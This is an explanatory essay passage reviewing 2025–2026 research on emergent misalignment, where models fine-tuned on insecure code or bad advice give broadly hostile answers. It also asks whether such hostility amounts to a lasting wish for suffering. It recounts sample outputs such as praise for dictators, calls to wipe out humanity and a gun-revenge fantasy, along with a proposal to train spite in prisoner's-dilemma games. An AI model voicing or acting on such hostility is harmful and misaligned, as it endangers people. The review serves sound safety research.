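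Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists properties that researchers could measure in AI systems because they might lead to deliberate suffering. It was written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent s-risks. The properties include making large threats, escalating conflicts, punishing wrongdoers too harshly, spite, vengefulness and a willingness to take risks. One project it describes would train a language model to behave spitefully in simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, and then test whether the spite carried over to other situations. None of these properties is a wish that grows with the number of victims, so an AI could have most of them and still have a bounded motive.

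### Models that turned hostile

Hostility has since appeared in an experiment that did not involve competition. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, GPT-4o, a more advanced OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for wiping out humanity. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

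*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The fairer estimate is 6%, from 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the hostility disappeared when the training examples presented the same faulty code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model treats the code as evidence about whoever wrote it. Somebody who secretly plants security holes is probably unpleasant in other ways too, so the model starts to write like an unpleasant person. A rival explanation is that the internal changes that help the model write bad code also happen to affect its other behaviour. The paper found that internal features already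 present before fine-tuning carried the broad misbehaviour in one model, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 publicly released models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code in two separate runs. Only two models, both very large, became broadly misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they turned hostile. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided the hostility by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the skill.

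Bad advice seems to cause the effect more readily than bad code. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. This happened even to a model whose earlier training had made it much better behaved than the others.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They measured hostility to humanity by how far fine-tuning moved a model from its original rate of hostile answers towards 100%. On average, Ministral-3-14B moved 46% of the way and Qwen3.8-27B didn't move at all, perhaps because the fine-tuning method changed less of that model. Some of Ministral's apparent hostility may be the result of damage, since it also did worse on tests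 of ability. Averaged across the models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. All eight models were much smaller than the two in which Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently.

Ordinary training also uses a much wider mix of material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in harmless examples. So emergent misalignment is real, but it depends heavily on the model, the data and the length of training. It shows that hostility can arise where nobody intended it, but not how often this would happen in practice.

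### From hostile answers to a lasting wish

Taylor says a system has a goal if it chooses actions it believes will make some result more likely, across a wide range of situations, including ones unlike its training. A model that recommends murder in one answer and gives sensible advice in the next doesn't meet this standard.

The hostile models also describe themselves inconsistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each version a description of a well-behaved AI and one of a dangerous AI, and asked which it resembled. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice almost always chose the dangerous one. Versions trained on insecure code, or on bad legal or security advice, chose the well-behaved one every time, even though they gave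 many harmful answers. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, the insecure-code version correctly identified its harmless answers 97% of the time but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found more agreement between words and behaviour. Across 15 models, those that expressed more harmful intentions also gave more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the 15 included ordinary models and models retrained to behave well, and differences between groups could produce much of that correlation. The models trained on code chose harmful intentions far less often (average score 0.19) than those trained on false trivia (0.92), which fits what Weckauff and colleagues found.

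Even a consistent model may only be playing a part. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model writing as a malicious character would describe itself as malicious even if it had no insight into its own workings. A sufficiently capable system that always played a torturer could still torture people. But researchers can change the part with more training, whereas a system with a stable wish for suffering and enough power would try to stop them.

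A harmful answer doesn't necessarily express a wish for suffering. Wiping out humanity would end human suffering along with human life, and bad financial advice can ruin someone without anyone wanting him to be miserable. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's examples comes closer to cruelty. They asked a model to finish a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, its answer was to end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it was to track the person down with a gun and make him beg for his life before shooting him. This is a revenge fantasy about one person who did something wrong, much like the human motives that critics consider limited.

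Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring how models respond to numbers, though they studied ordinary models. In *Utility Engineering*, they repeatedly asked language models which of two states of the world they preferred. Some choices involved different numbers of lives saved or amounts of well-being. They used the answers to estimate how much a model valued each quantity, then fitted a logarithmic curve, on which each extra life adds less value than the one before. The ­curve often fit very well.

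This suggests that the models respond to numbers, though less than linearly. The same kind of curve for victims would be only mildly reassuring, since the logarithmic agent in the worked example spends a fixed share of its resources on cruelty however many it has. A good fit to one curve also doesn't rule out others, and a model gives up nothing by choosing between two sentences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the inconsistency of today's hostile models may not last as models improve. The researchers also found that larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

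None of this shows whether a hostile model would want more victims. A search found no experiment that varied the number of victims for such a model, though one may exist. Researchers could give a hostile model a limited budget in an imaginary scenario and measure how much of it the model would give up to hurt one person, ten people or a thousand. If it gave up about a thousand times as much to hurt a thousand people as to hurt one, in many different scenarios, that would be evidence of a linear motive. If it gave up the same amount in both cases, its hostility would look more like a grudge.
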